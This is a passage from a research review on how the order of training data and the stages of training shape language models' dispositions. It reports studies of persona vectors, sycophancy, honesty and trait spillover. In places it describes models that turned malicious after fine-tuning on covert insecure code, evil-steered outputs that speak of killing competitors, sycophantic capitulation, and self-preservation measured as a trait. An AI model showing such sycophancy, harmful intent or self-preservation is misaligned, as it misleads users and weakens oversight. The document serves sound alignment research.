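Sweeney extends the formula from weights to behaviour by combining it with the gradient of the loss on a third dataset. This predicts which training order will give the lower loss on that dataset. After one step on each batch, the prediction was right for 98.1% of comparisons in supervised fine-tuning and 98.9% in DPO. After 20 steps on each, accuracy fell to 73.1% and 72.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. These experiments trained only part of the final layer, about 1–2% of the weights.

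*Commutator Memory* (Sweeney, September 2026) tested whether a model's finished weights reveal the order of its training. Sweeney trained two copies of each of four language models on two kinds of text, such as code and news, taking one step on each kind but in opposite orders. Comparing the difference between the two copies with the direction given by the formula correctly identified which order each copy was trained in for 66 of 72 cases (92%). It was right in all 36 cases for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and in 14 of 18 for the smallest model.

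The test needs both copies. With a single copy, it did better than chance on only one of the four models, so an outsider with a released model usually could not recover its training order this way.

The difference in loss was concentrated in a few tokens. When the two sources were code and legal text, nine of the 20 most affected tokens were digits. In one 4-billion-parameter model, giving less weight during training to the ten tokens that contributed most reduced the difference by a median of 32%. Doing the same to equally common tokens with formula scores near zero had almost no effect.

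The trace faded quickly. Sweeney then trained both copies identically on a third kind of text and measured how much of their original difference remained along the predicted direction. The median was 27% after four steps, 14% after eight and 7% after sixteen. In both runs that paired code with legal text, the trace had reversed by the fourth step.

This decay doesn't show how long the effects of a whole stage of training last, because a stage involves thousands of steps and moves the weights much further. Two copies can also come to differ in directions that the measure doesn't capture, and none of these experiments measured a disposition.

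Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. They usually use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients, so each batch continues to influence the weights for many steps. *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that this makes the order effect roughly proportional to η instead of η². In one calculated case, the first of 16 batches had delivered about 82% of its effect by the end of the window, and the last only 10%. With AdamW, the original formula picked the better order in 47% to 57% of trials, which is close to chance.

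Much of this larger effect may be temporary. With a simple running average, later steps deliver the rest of each batch's effect, and reshuffling the data can average out what remains. But the larger effect still adds noise to any experiment on training order. Sweeney compared two mixtures of mathematics and code using 25 shuffles of each. A comparison using one shuffle per mixture would have ranked them incorrectly 16.5% of the time at the lowest learning rate and 43.7% at the highest. If the true gap between two recipes is half the standard deviation caused by shuffling, a reliable comparison needs about 63 runs of each.

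### Critical periods in vision networks

The best-known evidence that early training can do permanent damage comes from image recognition. Kittens that cannot see through one eye during a certain period after birth never recover normal vision in it. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) looked for a similar effect in neural networks by blurring the images early in training, as a cataract would.

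The networks then trained on sharp images for 160 epochs (passes through the data), the same number as a network that had never seen blurred ones. If the blur had lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error was up to three times as high. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it began about 30 epochs into training, and little or no harm when it began much later.

Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them. Achille and colleagues explain that noise teaches the network nothing about images, while blur teaches it that they contain no fine detail. They also measured how strongly the network's output depended on the weights in each layer. A network that started on blurred images relied mostly on its top layer. If the blur ended early, the network shifted back towards its middle layers, but it could not do this if the blur ended after the critical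 period.

*On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the effect and found a larger one when training began with only 1,000 images, even though 160 epochs on the full dataset followed. Early data can therefore do harm by being too narrow, even if it isn't corrupted. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found critical periods in much simpler networks and traced them to network depth and the structure of the data.

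A network with two inputs is a closer parallel to gating. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), blurring one input early in training permanently reduced the network's use of it. Accuracy fell much less because the network learned to rely on the other input, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the change.

Much of this may not apply to values. When Achille and colleagues turned the images upside down or scrambled their labels during early training, the networks recovered fully. Those changes left the fine detail in the images, so the networks could still learn the basic features they needed later. Teaching an assistant to be honest or to accept correction seems more like changing the labels than blurring the images, since pretraining has already given the model its basic features. Critical periods are therefore a better reason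 to choose pretraining data carefully than to prefer a particular order of post-training.

### Data whose effect depends on the stage of training

The dog and sparrow experiment described earlier comes from a general theory of when data matter. Lee and colleagues measure one example's influence on another by how much the loss on the second would change if the first had more weight in training. Standard methods calculate this once, for the finished model. Lee and colleagues' theory predicts that influence can change sign during training and that it often peaks when the model moves from one solution to another.

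The peak occurs because a model in transition is, in effect, divided between an old solution and a new one. If the new one has probability p, part of the influence between two examples is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half. This part is also larger for examples on which the two solutions differ most in loss. The theory treats training as a form of Bayesian updating, and its link to actual gradient descent is unproven.

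Retraining experiments support the prediction about timing. Lee and colleagues briefly removed an example from the training of the small network that learned about animals and plants. The loss changed most when the removal coincided with the predicted peak. They also trained a small language model with extra weight on text with repeated patterns, which teaches models to continue a sequence they have seen before. The extra weight sped up learning much more when the model was just beginning to acquire this skill than it did earlier.

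Very early in training, examples of opening brackets helped the larger Pythia language models learn about closing brackets, and vice versa. As the models learned to tell the two apart, examples of one began to hinder learning about the other.

The retraining experiments changed when the data appeared during ordinary training. They did not train one skill separately to see how it altered the learning of another. They also dealt with brackets and repeated patterns, which are very different from honesty.

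### Choosing among characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, an example answer is evidence about what sort of character would give it, and training on the answer makes the Assistant more like that character.

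This would explain why models trained to write insecure code without telling the user have gone on to express a wish to harm people, since the code would be evidence of a malicious character. The same training does not have this effect when the user's prompt asks for insecure code, which would make the code evidence of following instructions.

Studies of models' internals also provide evidence for the theory. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which the internal feature that most strongly controlled this broader misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Another study found that a direction associated with being an assistant already exists in models before post-training. Marks and colleagues caution that current methods may find features left over from pretraining more easily than new ones, which would make the theory look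 better supported than it is.

The theory gives a reason why pretraining could change the effect of post-training. Both an honest character and a flatterer would concede a real error, so training a model on such concessions will probably leave it with whichever character its earlier training made more likely. This assumes that post-training connects the values in the pretraining text to the Assistant. Whether it does is a problem sometimes called persona binding.

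It is less clear that the order of two batches within post-training should matter. If the model only did Bayesian updating on its beliefs about the Assistant, order would make no difference. Each piece of evidence would multiply the odds by its strength, and the product is the same in any order.

Suppose that the odds of the Assistant being a certain character start at 1 to 9, or 10%. Training on batch A multiplies the odds by 9, and training on batch B multiplies them by 4. Training on both gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, in either order. But B raises the probability by 30 points after A, from 50% to 80%, and by only 21 points without A, from 10% to 31%. If neutral training leaves the odds unchanged, this 9-point difference is a gating effect under the definition given earlier, even though the order of the batches doesn't affect the result. Measured in log-odds, B's gain is the same with or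 without A, so there is no gating effect.

Under this theory, order can matter only if training departs from simple updating. For example, training might partly erase earlier evidence or change the characters themselves. Order can also matter in reinforcement learning, because a model's early dispositions affect the answers it is later trained on.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the theory explains an assistant's behaviour. They leave open whether models will remain like characters as developers use more reinforcement learning, a question that a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *the persona selection model* considers especially important.

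### Whether longer training removes the difference

Alignment researchers use the term path dependence for how much a finished model depends on the details of its training. If path dependence is high, structures that form early remain in use, and a test halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model. If it is low, later training replaces those structures, and models that started differently end up much the same.

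The evidence on path dependence is mixed. The circuits that let language models continue repeated patterns form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes, which suggests that training tends to follow a common course. Reinforcement learning, however, often gives quite different results when only the random seed changes. Path dependence probably varies between training processes, so evidence from pretraining may not apply to post-training.

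In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) give the most direct test of data order in pretraining. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, either shuffled or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, how common the words are, or the variety of verbs. The sorted and shuffled runs used the same samples.

To compare how training progressed, the researchers calculated 14 statistics from the weights at each checkpoint, such as the weights' overall size, and fitted a statistical model that sorts checkpoints into five phases. The smallest models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of their training data, but the time they spent in each phase differed. For example, sorting by word frequency kept the model longer in one intermediate phase, while the other two curricula kept it longer in the next.

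Order still affected what the models could do. Sorting by verb variety improved accuracy on one kind of question grammar by about nine percentage points on average, although the largest of these models did not benefit. Sorting by word frequency reduced accuracy on phrases such as "at most" and "at least" by about 14 points. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb ordering in a small model, much of the accuracy gain disappeared. Training stability clearly differed between orderings in the small models, but it differed less at 410 million parameters and in a limited comparison at 1 billion.

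These results support the view that order matters less in larger models, but only for ordering text by linguistic features. Two models could pass through the same five phases and still differ in honesty, because the statistics describe the models' weights, not their behaviour. Each model saw every sample only once, and the sorted runs ended on different kinds of text, so a recency effect could explain some of the remaining differences in accuracy.

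Whether mixed training would remove a difference in values should depend on which examples the mixture contains. Suppose one copy of a model has learned to concede only when the user is right, and another to concede whenever the user objects. Examples in which the user is always right fit both habits, so the difference could persist however long training goes on. Adding examples in which the user is wrong and the model should hold its position would penalise the second habit. The two copies should then converge, unless models tend to drift back towards earlier behaviour, as work on "alignment elasticity" suggests they might.

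## What checkpoint series show about when dispositions form

An early disposition can change how a model learns a later one only if earlier training has left some trace of it before the later training starts. Researchers have looked for such traces in series of checkpoints. These studies examine when a disposition appears, but none changed one disposition to test the effect on another.

### Persona vectors during pretraining

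Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during its pretraining. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that corresponds to a trait like these.

To find the vector for evil, the researchers wrote pairs of descriptions of a man called Alex, who wants to harm people in one and to help them in the other. Each prompt then opened a situation, such as Alex finding his neighbour's wallet full of cash, and the model continued the text. The third-person format was necessary because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. GPT-4.1-mini scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for how well it fitted the description and for how coherent it was, and the researchers kept those that scored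 above 50 on both. The vector is then a difference between two averages, taken at one layer of the network:

v = average activation in evil continuations − average activation in harmless ones

Steering tests whether this direction does anything. While the model continues a neutral prompt, the researchers add the vector to the activation h at the same layer:

h → h + c·μ·v/‖v‖

‖v‖ is the vector's length and μ is the average activation length at that layer, so c = 0.5 gives a push half as long as a typical activation. Activation lengths vary a lot during pretraining, so scaling by μ keeps the push comparable between checkpoints. The steering effect is the rise in the trait's score compared with the same model without the push.

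Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated this at 17 checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. Working vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. At 21 billion tokens, the researchers asked the model how Alex would deal with business competitors. Without steering, it wrote vaguely about producing things nobody else could, but with the evil vector, it wrote that the only way to get rid of the competitors was to kill them. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors built from continuations with shuffled labels.

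The traits became steerable at different rates. Steering towards evil reached its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humour was only weakly steerable even at the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues think this is because evil is common and simple in web text, whereas jokes require skills that the base model is still learning. The 0.22% figure partly reflects when the model learned to write coherent text, which the method requires, so the true onsets could be earlier.

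The early vectors also steered the finished assistant, after all its post-training, even though they pointed in a rather different direction from the vectors extracted at the end of pretraining. The cosine between the two sets was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That difference is less significant than it sounds, because vectors for the same trait can differ considerably even within one checkpoint. When the researchers extracted evil vectors from a single checkpoint using descriptions, dialogues and stories, the cosines between them were below 0.5, and all three vectors worked.

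In Apertus-8B, a multilingual model with different training data, the vectors were already present at the earliest public checkpoint, 1.4% of the way through pretraining. But a direction that forms early does not always keep its influence. In an exception to the rest of the pattern, evil vectors from checkpoints before 13 trillion of the model's 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

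### Representing a trait and having it

A persona vector shows that a model can portray a trait, but not that it tends to act that way. At the end of pretraining, Olmo 3's unsteered continuations scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil, and adding the evil vector raised the score by about 13 points. The model had a usable representation of villains but hardly ever wrote like a villain without steering, as the persona selection model would predict.

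The same caution applies to moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found a separate direction for each of five kinds of moral concern, including loyalty, authority and sanctity, in all seven base models it tested. But a model can recognise an appeal to loyalty without favouring loyalty when it gives advice.

A representation that affects behaviour may not do so throughout training. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated how much switching off each internal feature on its own would hurt a model's performance on grammar questions. One feature in a small Pythia model responds to the word "man". Of its total effect across three checkpoints, 52% came at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Testing only the middle checkpoint would have made the feature seem unimportant.

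### How quickly fine-tuning sets a model's stances

Bhatia and colleagues measured what models say in answer to their 550 value-laden questions, which is closer to a disposition, and they did so throughout post-training. They summarise the curve for each stance with two numbers. Drift magnitude is the change in the stance's average probability between the start and end of a training phase. Drift time measures how soon the change happens:

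drift time = steps until the curve is close to its highest or lowest point / total steps in the phase

"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of that point.

One study fine-tuned two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 base models. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. Its stance settled after 9% of training (a drift time of 0.09), about a quarter of the way through the first of three passes over the data. Training it on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive one by 0.15. Both datasets teach a base model to answer questions, so learning to answer can't explain most of the rise in neutrality with WildChat.

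After SFT, Bhatia and colleagues applied preference optimisation, comparing DPO with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model, and with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO. They describe the effect of standard preference data as minimal, which fits their results on abortion better than those on climate change. On abortion, no stance changed by more than 0.13 under any method. On climate change, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.01 with DPO, 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO. The low drift times in this phase are also less informative than they seem, because a curve that barely moves is close to its extreme almost from the start.

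To find out whether the methods or the data were responsible, the team built preference data with a clear contrast in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, a model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version of the dataset marked the supporting answers as better, and the other marked the opposing ones.

DPO raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 when these data favoured support, a stance SFT had already made likely. When the data favoured opposition, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards it. SimPO raised support by only 0.15. PPO hardly changed support in either direction because it penalises departures from the SFT model. Weakening that penalty allowed larger shifts.

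The DPO result resembles gating, because preference training had more effect when it agreed with what SFT had taught. But Bhatia and colleagues kept the starting model fixed and reversed the preference data, whereas a test of gating would give the same preference data to models with different starting stances. Evidence of a cascade would also have to involve two dispositions, and this experiment followed only one stance through both stages.

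Some evidence suggests that SFT matters just as much in much larger models. Researchers at Google DeepMind applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. In tests covering ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and cheating on a programming task, these versions behaved much like the released models, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The researchers had not expected this and caution that it may not apply to other model families. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining.

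### Sycophancy has no single starting date

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) track sycophancy across 741 checkpoints of 30 models, using 240 moral scenarios. In one scenario, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers write the model's first verdict themselves, for example that this was wrong. The user then says they are fairly confident it was acceptable, and the model gives a second verdict. Huang and Cai measure how much more often the model abandons the first verdict after the user disagrees than after a neutral remark.

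In Olmo 3, this extra rate of giving in was 0.24 at the end of the main pretraining stage and jumped to 0.59 within the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, when data containing instructions came in. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could already steer this model towards sycophancy at 21 billion tokens, so a direction for sycophancy existed trillions of tokens before the largest rise in the behaviour. In Apertus, the rate stayed low until SFT raised it from 0.10 to 0.27. K2-Horizon gave in readily from its first public checkpoint. The data, the training objective and other factors all change between stages, so Huang and Cai don't claim to know which change caused each rise.

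An average can also stay the same while the behaviour behind it changes. The released models Hermes 3 and Meta's assistant come from the same Llama 3.1 base. On the peanut question, the user's opinion raised the probability of switching from 0.12 to 0.94 for Hermes 3, but only from 0.49 to 0.60 for Meta's model. Huang and Cai tested how well earlier checkpoints predict which questions a released model will give in on, after allowing for how the checkpoint answers without pressure. For six models that share a base with others, using the base as the predictor removed at most 15% of the remaining error, while using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98%.

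This is hard to reconcile with Moskvoretskii and colleagues' conclusion that pretraining sets a persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". Post-training seems to determine many of the cases in which the model gives sycophantic answers, even when it barely changes their frequency.

The two methods also give different results for DPO. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SFT weakened steering only towards rudeness, and that steering towards evil and sycophancy lost much of its effect at the DPO stage. They interpret this as DPO suppressing the harmful traits. But Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that Olmo 3 was slightly more sycophantic after DPO than after SFT on all three of their tests. For example, the rate at which it abandoned a correct answer rose from 60.5% to 63.8%. Apparently a model can become harder to push towards a trait without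 showing any less of it.

Across three model families and the same three tests, Yang and colleagues found that the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was always at least 92% of the model's score after preference training, which fits the results on stances. But when sycophancy appears to form depends on the test. In Olmo 3, SFT lowered the rate of abandoning correct answers from 78.4% to 60.5%, while the score for flattering or evasive personal advice rose from 52.9% to 83.9%.

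### Different runs learn in similar orders

Different training runs largely follow the same course in basic language learning, which makes results from a single run more useful. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, trained small models of three architectures with six random seeds each. They saved 73 checkpoints per run, 1,314 in all, in a collection they call Parc. For a given seed, all three architectures were trained on the same text in the same order.

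All the models went through the same phases. Their predictions first followed how common each word is, and then increasingly how often it comes after the preceding few words. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more, even between architectures. The same phases appeared in older models with up to 12 billion parameters, although the timing varied.

Specific language skills also tend to appear in a consistent order. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2 from different seeds and tested them every 100 steps on 96 aspects of grammar and meaning. They counted a skill as learned once a model reached 90% of its final accuracy on it. The order in which models learned the skills correlated at 0.74 on average between pairs of models. Of the 48 models, 46 learned three sentence structures in the same order as children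 do.

Nearly all the skills, including those the models mastered last, began to improve within the first 300 steps. The models were learning them in parallel at different speeds, so the learning curves don't show that the early skills support the later ones. Evanson and colleagues suggest that the late skills may have taken longer because they are rarer in text or more complex, but their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

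Some apparent skills were also shortcuts. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" because the nearest noun, "lady", is singular, without identifying "cat" as the subject. On the hardest structure, the models did no better than chance when the two nouns differed in number. A values test could mislead in the same way if, for example, a model scored well on honesty only because honest answers tend to sound cautious.

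*What do Language Models Learn and When?* comes closer to testing whether one skill depends on another, because some of its tasks combine simpler ones. For instance, turning "write" into "WRITING" requires adding "-ing" and then capitalising the word. Models usually reached a fixed accuracy on a combined task only after reaching it on the simpler tasks.

Simple arithmetic could produce much of that order. If a model gets each of two steps right 70% of the time, independently, it will get the combination right only 49% of the time. Each step would then pass a 50% threshold before the combination did, even if learning one step didn't help the model learn the other. The similarity in order across model families also disappeared when the researchers dated each skill by when it reached a fraction of the model's best score instead of a fixed accuracy. The order in which skills appear can therefore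 depend on how a researcher defines having learned them.

### What one run cannot show

A cross-lagged analysis of children compares hundreds of individuals, while a series of checkpoints from one training run describes only one. Asking each checkpoint more questions gives a more precise picture of that run but doesn't show how other runs would vary. Huang and Cai acknowledge, for instance, that their confidence intervals cover variation between questions but not between training runs.

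All of a model's dispositions also develop on the same clock. They share a learning rate, which developers usually lower as training goes on, and they all become easier to measure as the model becomes more fluent. This is enough to produce a convincing false cascade. Suppose that honesty and acceptance of correction both grow with fluency and have no effect on each other, but correction is one checkpoint behind. Their scores might be:

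| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 |
| Acceptance of correction | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 80 |

Each correction score equals the previous honesty score, so a regression of correction on the earlier scores for both would give honesty a coefficient of 1 and correction a coefficient of 0, with no error. The random-intercept model can't help, because with only one run, the average score at each checkpoint is that run's own score and every deviation from it is zero.

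With many seeds, researchers could subtract the average curve and see whether runs that are unusually honest at one checkpoint are unusually open to correction at the next. But runs that learn everything slightly faster would still be ahead on both. There may also be little variation to analyse if runs differ as little in their values as the Parc models do in predicting words. Huang and Cai's models vary much more, but they differ in data, size and training method all at once.

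If models learn A before B in every run, even a large number of runs won't show what happens to B without A. Branched runs can supply that comparison.

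## Whether a model's dispositions move together because of one shared trait

Branched runs can show that honesty training also changes how a model responds to correction, but they don't by themselves show whether a shared trait is responsible. The main reason to suspect such a trait is that models that behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others.

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) measured this in 24 models from nine developers. Their 904 scenarios cover 37 behaviours, such as honesty, resistance to jailbreaks and acceptance of shutdown. In one scenario, a user has a business plan whose finances don't work and defends it by mentioning their experience at a startup accelerator. The model does well if it maintains its criticism and badly if it drops it because of the credentials alone. Claude Opus 4.5 scored every conversation from 1 to 5.

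Petrova and Burden then calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 37 scores that captures the most variation between models. It explained 60.2% of the variance, and the next component explained 7.8%. In random data of the same size, the first component would rarely explain more than about 14%. Petrova and Burden compare the first component, as a general alignment factor, to general intelligence, and suggest that training on one behaviour may improve others.

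Self-preservation was the only behaviour that did not rise with the factor. Its loading (its correlation with the factor) was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of 24 models, so self-preservation looks unrelated to the factor rather than opposed to it.

The factor could simply be general ability. To check, Petrova and Burden compared it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation was 0.72 across the 19 models with an index score, so ability accounts for about 52% of the variation in the factor. With so few models, the true share could plausibly be between about 16% and 78%.

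### Why developers could produce the same factor

Petrova and Burden acknowledge that 24 models are too few to establish the relations among 37 behaviours. The models are also not independent of each other. Anthropic's three models scored between 4.33 and 4.66 overall, while Mistral's three scored between 2.92 and 3.16. Differences between developers account for about 85% of the variance in overall scores, compared with an average of about 35% if the models were shuffled between developers.

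Suppose that a model's honesty and its acceptance of correction each depend only on how much data its developer used to train that disposition. Developers who pay for a lot of honesty data probably also pay for a lot of correction data, so the two dispositions would correlate strongly across models. But doubling a model's honesty data would not change its acceptance of correction, because the correlation would come from developers' budgets rather than anything inside the model. Petrova and Burden mention this possibility.

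The judge, Claude Opus 4.5, may also inflate the correlations, just as a worried mother who rates both her son's behaviour and his schoolwork can make them look more closely related than they are. Its scores largely agreed with those of human raters (a correlation of 0.84), but the judge and the raters seldom agreed on which specific failings a conversation contained. A favourable general impression of a model could therefore lead the judge to raise its scores on many behaviours at once.

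The number of factors also depends on what researchers measure. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) looked only at refusals and found one dominant factor across kinds of harmful request. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found six factors in records of 80 models at work, including how much they plan and how talkative they are. It analysed actions and language separately, though, so its method could not have produced a single factor for both. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) reduces the values Claude expresses in 300,000 conversations to four axes, one of which runs from emotional warmth to rigour.

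A single factor is more likely when every score runs from bad to good, as in Petrova and Burden's scenarios. Warmth and rigour are both good, but a model can have more of one at the expense of the other.

### Training one trait and measuring 23 others

Changing one trait in a model and measuring the others removes differences between developers from the comparison. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) did this for 24 traits, including cooperation, sycophancy, power-seeking and honesty-humility, in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They used a 9-billion-parameter Qwen assistant, its base model and a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model.

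The researchers brought out traits in four ways, although they could not use all four on every model. Two used only prompts, one with an instruction and the other with eight example answers. The other two were SFT on 50 example answers and GRPO with a judge's score for the trait as the reward. Each run targeted one trait, and they then tested the model on all 24, using at least 100 new questions for each. They had already removed or rewritten questions that also tested other traits.

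The results form a spillover matrix, with a row for each trait targeted and a column for each trait measured. Each entry is

S(A→B) = score on B after targeting A − score on B before

Before subtracting, Hunter and colleagues convert the judge's scores to log-odds, so that moving from 95 to 99 counts for more than moving from 50 to 54, and divide by the trait's standard deviation. The diagonal entries show whether each run moved its target trait. They dropped 24 of the 240 main runs because that trait moved by less than 0.2. One of the dropped runs was SFT for honesty-humility on the Qwen assistant.

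In the median run, the other traits moved on average 0.27 times as far as the target trait. If a run raised its target by two standard deviations, the others would typically move by about half a standard deviation, up or down. Spillover from SFT on one model correlated at 0.71 with spillover from the same training on the other two models, so these effects are mostly not random. Spillover also depended on the training method, with a correlation of only 0.42 between SFT and GRPO.

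Some spillover goes against what the traits' names suggest. SFT on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, and lowered care for the user by 0.52. SFT on claiming to be sentient raised self-preservation by 1.10.

### Drift that any training can cause

Much of the spillover has little to do with the trait being trained. To predict how SFT on cooperation will affect power-seeking, for example, one can take the average effect on power-seeking of all the other SFT runs. Forecasts made this way correlated at 0.58 with the measured spillover. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts correlated at only about 0.35, even though it knew which trait each run targeted and could read the test questions. Hunter and colleagues call the average effect "drift". It probably also explains part of the 0.71 agreement between models, if they drift in similar ways.

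They also trained each model on neutral examples that were not meant to bring out any trait. In the Qwen assistant, this neutral training shifted traits about half as much as training on one trait typically shifted the others. Both targeted and neutral training made the assistant show less care for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient.

This drift mostly moved the Qwen assistant back towards its base model. Across the 24 traits, drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between the two models, or 0.72 after allowing for a general pull towards the middle of the scale. Hunter and colleagues suggest that almost any fine-tuning undoes some of the character that post-training gave the model.

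If so, the extent to which a model retains its assistant training would be a kind of shared trait. Honesty and acceptance of correction could both fall after training on something unrelated, and a researcher who measured only those two might conclude that one had caused the other to fall. The definition of gating therefore compares honesty training with an equal amount of neutral training.

An earlier version of the study found a similar pattern inside a smaller Qwen base model. The researchers measured how SFT on each of 24 traits changed the model's average activations on neutral prompts. All 276 pairs of changes had positive cosine similarity, including pairs of traits that had opposite effects on behaviour. A component common to all the runs made up about half the length of each change.

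### Why lopsided spillover doesn't rule out a shared trait

SFT on honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, but SFT on narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. Such asymmetries were common. The effect of trait A on trait B correlated with a forecast based on the effect of B on A at 0.56 for GRPO, but at only 0.18 for SFT.

It is tempting to take a lopsided result as evidence that one disposition influences the other and that no shared trait is involved. But a single trait can easily produce one. Suppose that all training acts through one trait. Let p be how far training on a disposition pushes the trait, and let l be the disposition's loading, which here means how much it changes when the trait moves by one unit. Then

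S(A→B) = p_A · l_B

S(B→A) = p_B · l_A

If training on A pushes the shared trait by 1 and training on B pushes it by 0.5, and the loadings are 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, the spillover is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 from A to B and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from B to A. The first effect is eight times the second, although neither disposition influences the other. The spillover would be symmetrical only if the pushes were proportional to the loadings.

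The training data may explain why SFT was less symmetrical than GRPO. GRPO trains a model on its own answers, whereas SFT trains it to imitate another model's answers, which carry other features of that model along with the target trait. When Hunter and colleagues trained a Llama model on neutral answers written by a Qwen model, the Llama model's traits moved towards the Qwen model's, with a correlation of 0.90.

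### A product test for a single trait

A better test uses four dispositions. Train one copy of a model on A and another on B, and measure C and D in both. If all the training acts through one trait, then

S(A→C) · S(B→D) = S(A→D) · S(B→C)

because both sides equal p_A · p_B · l_C · l_D. In other words, if training on A moves C twice as far as D, training on B must do so too. The test works however unequal the pushes and loadings are.

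Four of Hunter and colleagues' published averages allow a rough test of whether a single trait explains the changes. SFT on cooperation raised harmful compliance by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, while SFT on spitefulness raised them by 1.2 and 0.65. With a single trait, 0.84 × 0.65 and 0.62 × 1.2 should be about equal. They are 0.55 and 0.74, and would have been equal if SFT on spitefulness had raised punitiveness by 0.89 instead of 0.65. With only one run per trait on each model, a gap of that size isn't strong evidence against a single trait.

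Drift can make the test pass even when the targets had no influence. If every run had the same effects whatever its target, all the rows of the matrix would be identical and the products would match. Drift can also make the test fail when there is a single shared trait. With the earlier pushes of 1 and 0.5, and loadings of 0.2 for C and 0.8 for D, both products are 0.08. Adding a drift of 0.3 to C alone raises its effects from 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.4, so the products become 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32.

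Researchers should therefore subtract the drift first, which could change the result a lot. In the Qwen assistant, the average SFT run raised harmful compliance by 0.56, two thirds of the three-model average for cooperation.

Even matching products would not show what the trait is, because they would appear whenever all the effects pass through a single route, which could be one of the dispositions itself. The mutualism model would also produce them if all abilities helped one another equally.

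Factor analysis applies much the same idea to the whole matrix. Hunter and colleagues used 19 of the traits and first subtracted each method's average effect, which removes most of the drift. They kept three factors, which together explain about half the variance. The first combines narcissism, claims of superintelligence, risk-taking, power-seeking and sycophancy. The second has agreeableness and care for the user at one end and punitiveness and spite at the other. The third combines honesty-humility, cooperation and rule-based ethics. All three factors appeared in each of the three models. Self-preservation belonged to none of these factors, and it was similarly separate from Petrova and Burden's factor.

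This is better evidence against a single trait than the lopsided effects are, but it comes from prompting and training combined. The SFT runs alone supported only one or two factors, though 14 to 18 runs per model could hardly have supported many more. Acceptance of correction was not among the 24 traits. Honesty-humility and sycophancy were on different factors, so a cascade between them would be harder to attribute to a shared trait than one between honesty and cooperation.

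### Training on one value at a time

A second study used far more data per run and tested only desirable values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, respecting a user's choices and not preaching. They trained four Olmo and Qwen base models on 49 of these values, one value at a time, using either 4,000 preference pairs for DPO or about 5,000 example answers for SFT.

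To measure a value, they used scenarios in which it conflicts with another and the model has to choose between two actions. If a is the share of scenarios in which the original model acts on the value, and a′ is the share after training on a different value, the effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) if the share rises, and (a′ − a)/a if it falls

A rise from 60% to 80% gives G = 0.5, because training has closed half the remaining gap.

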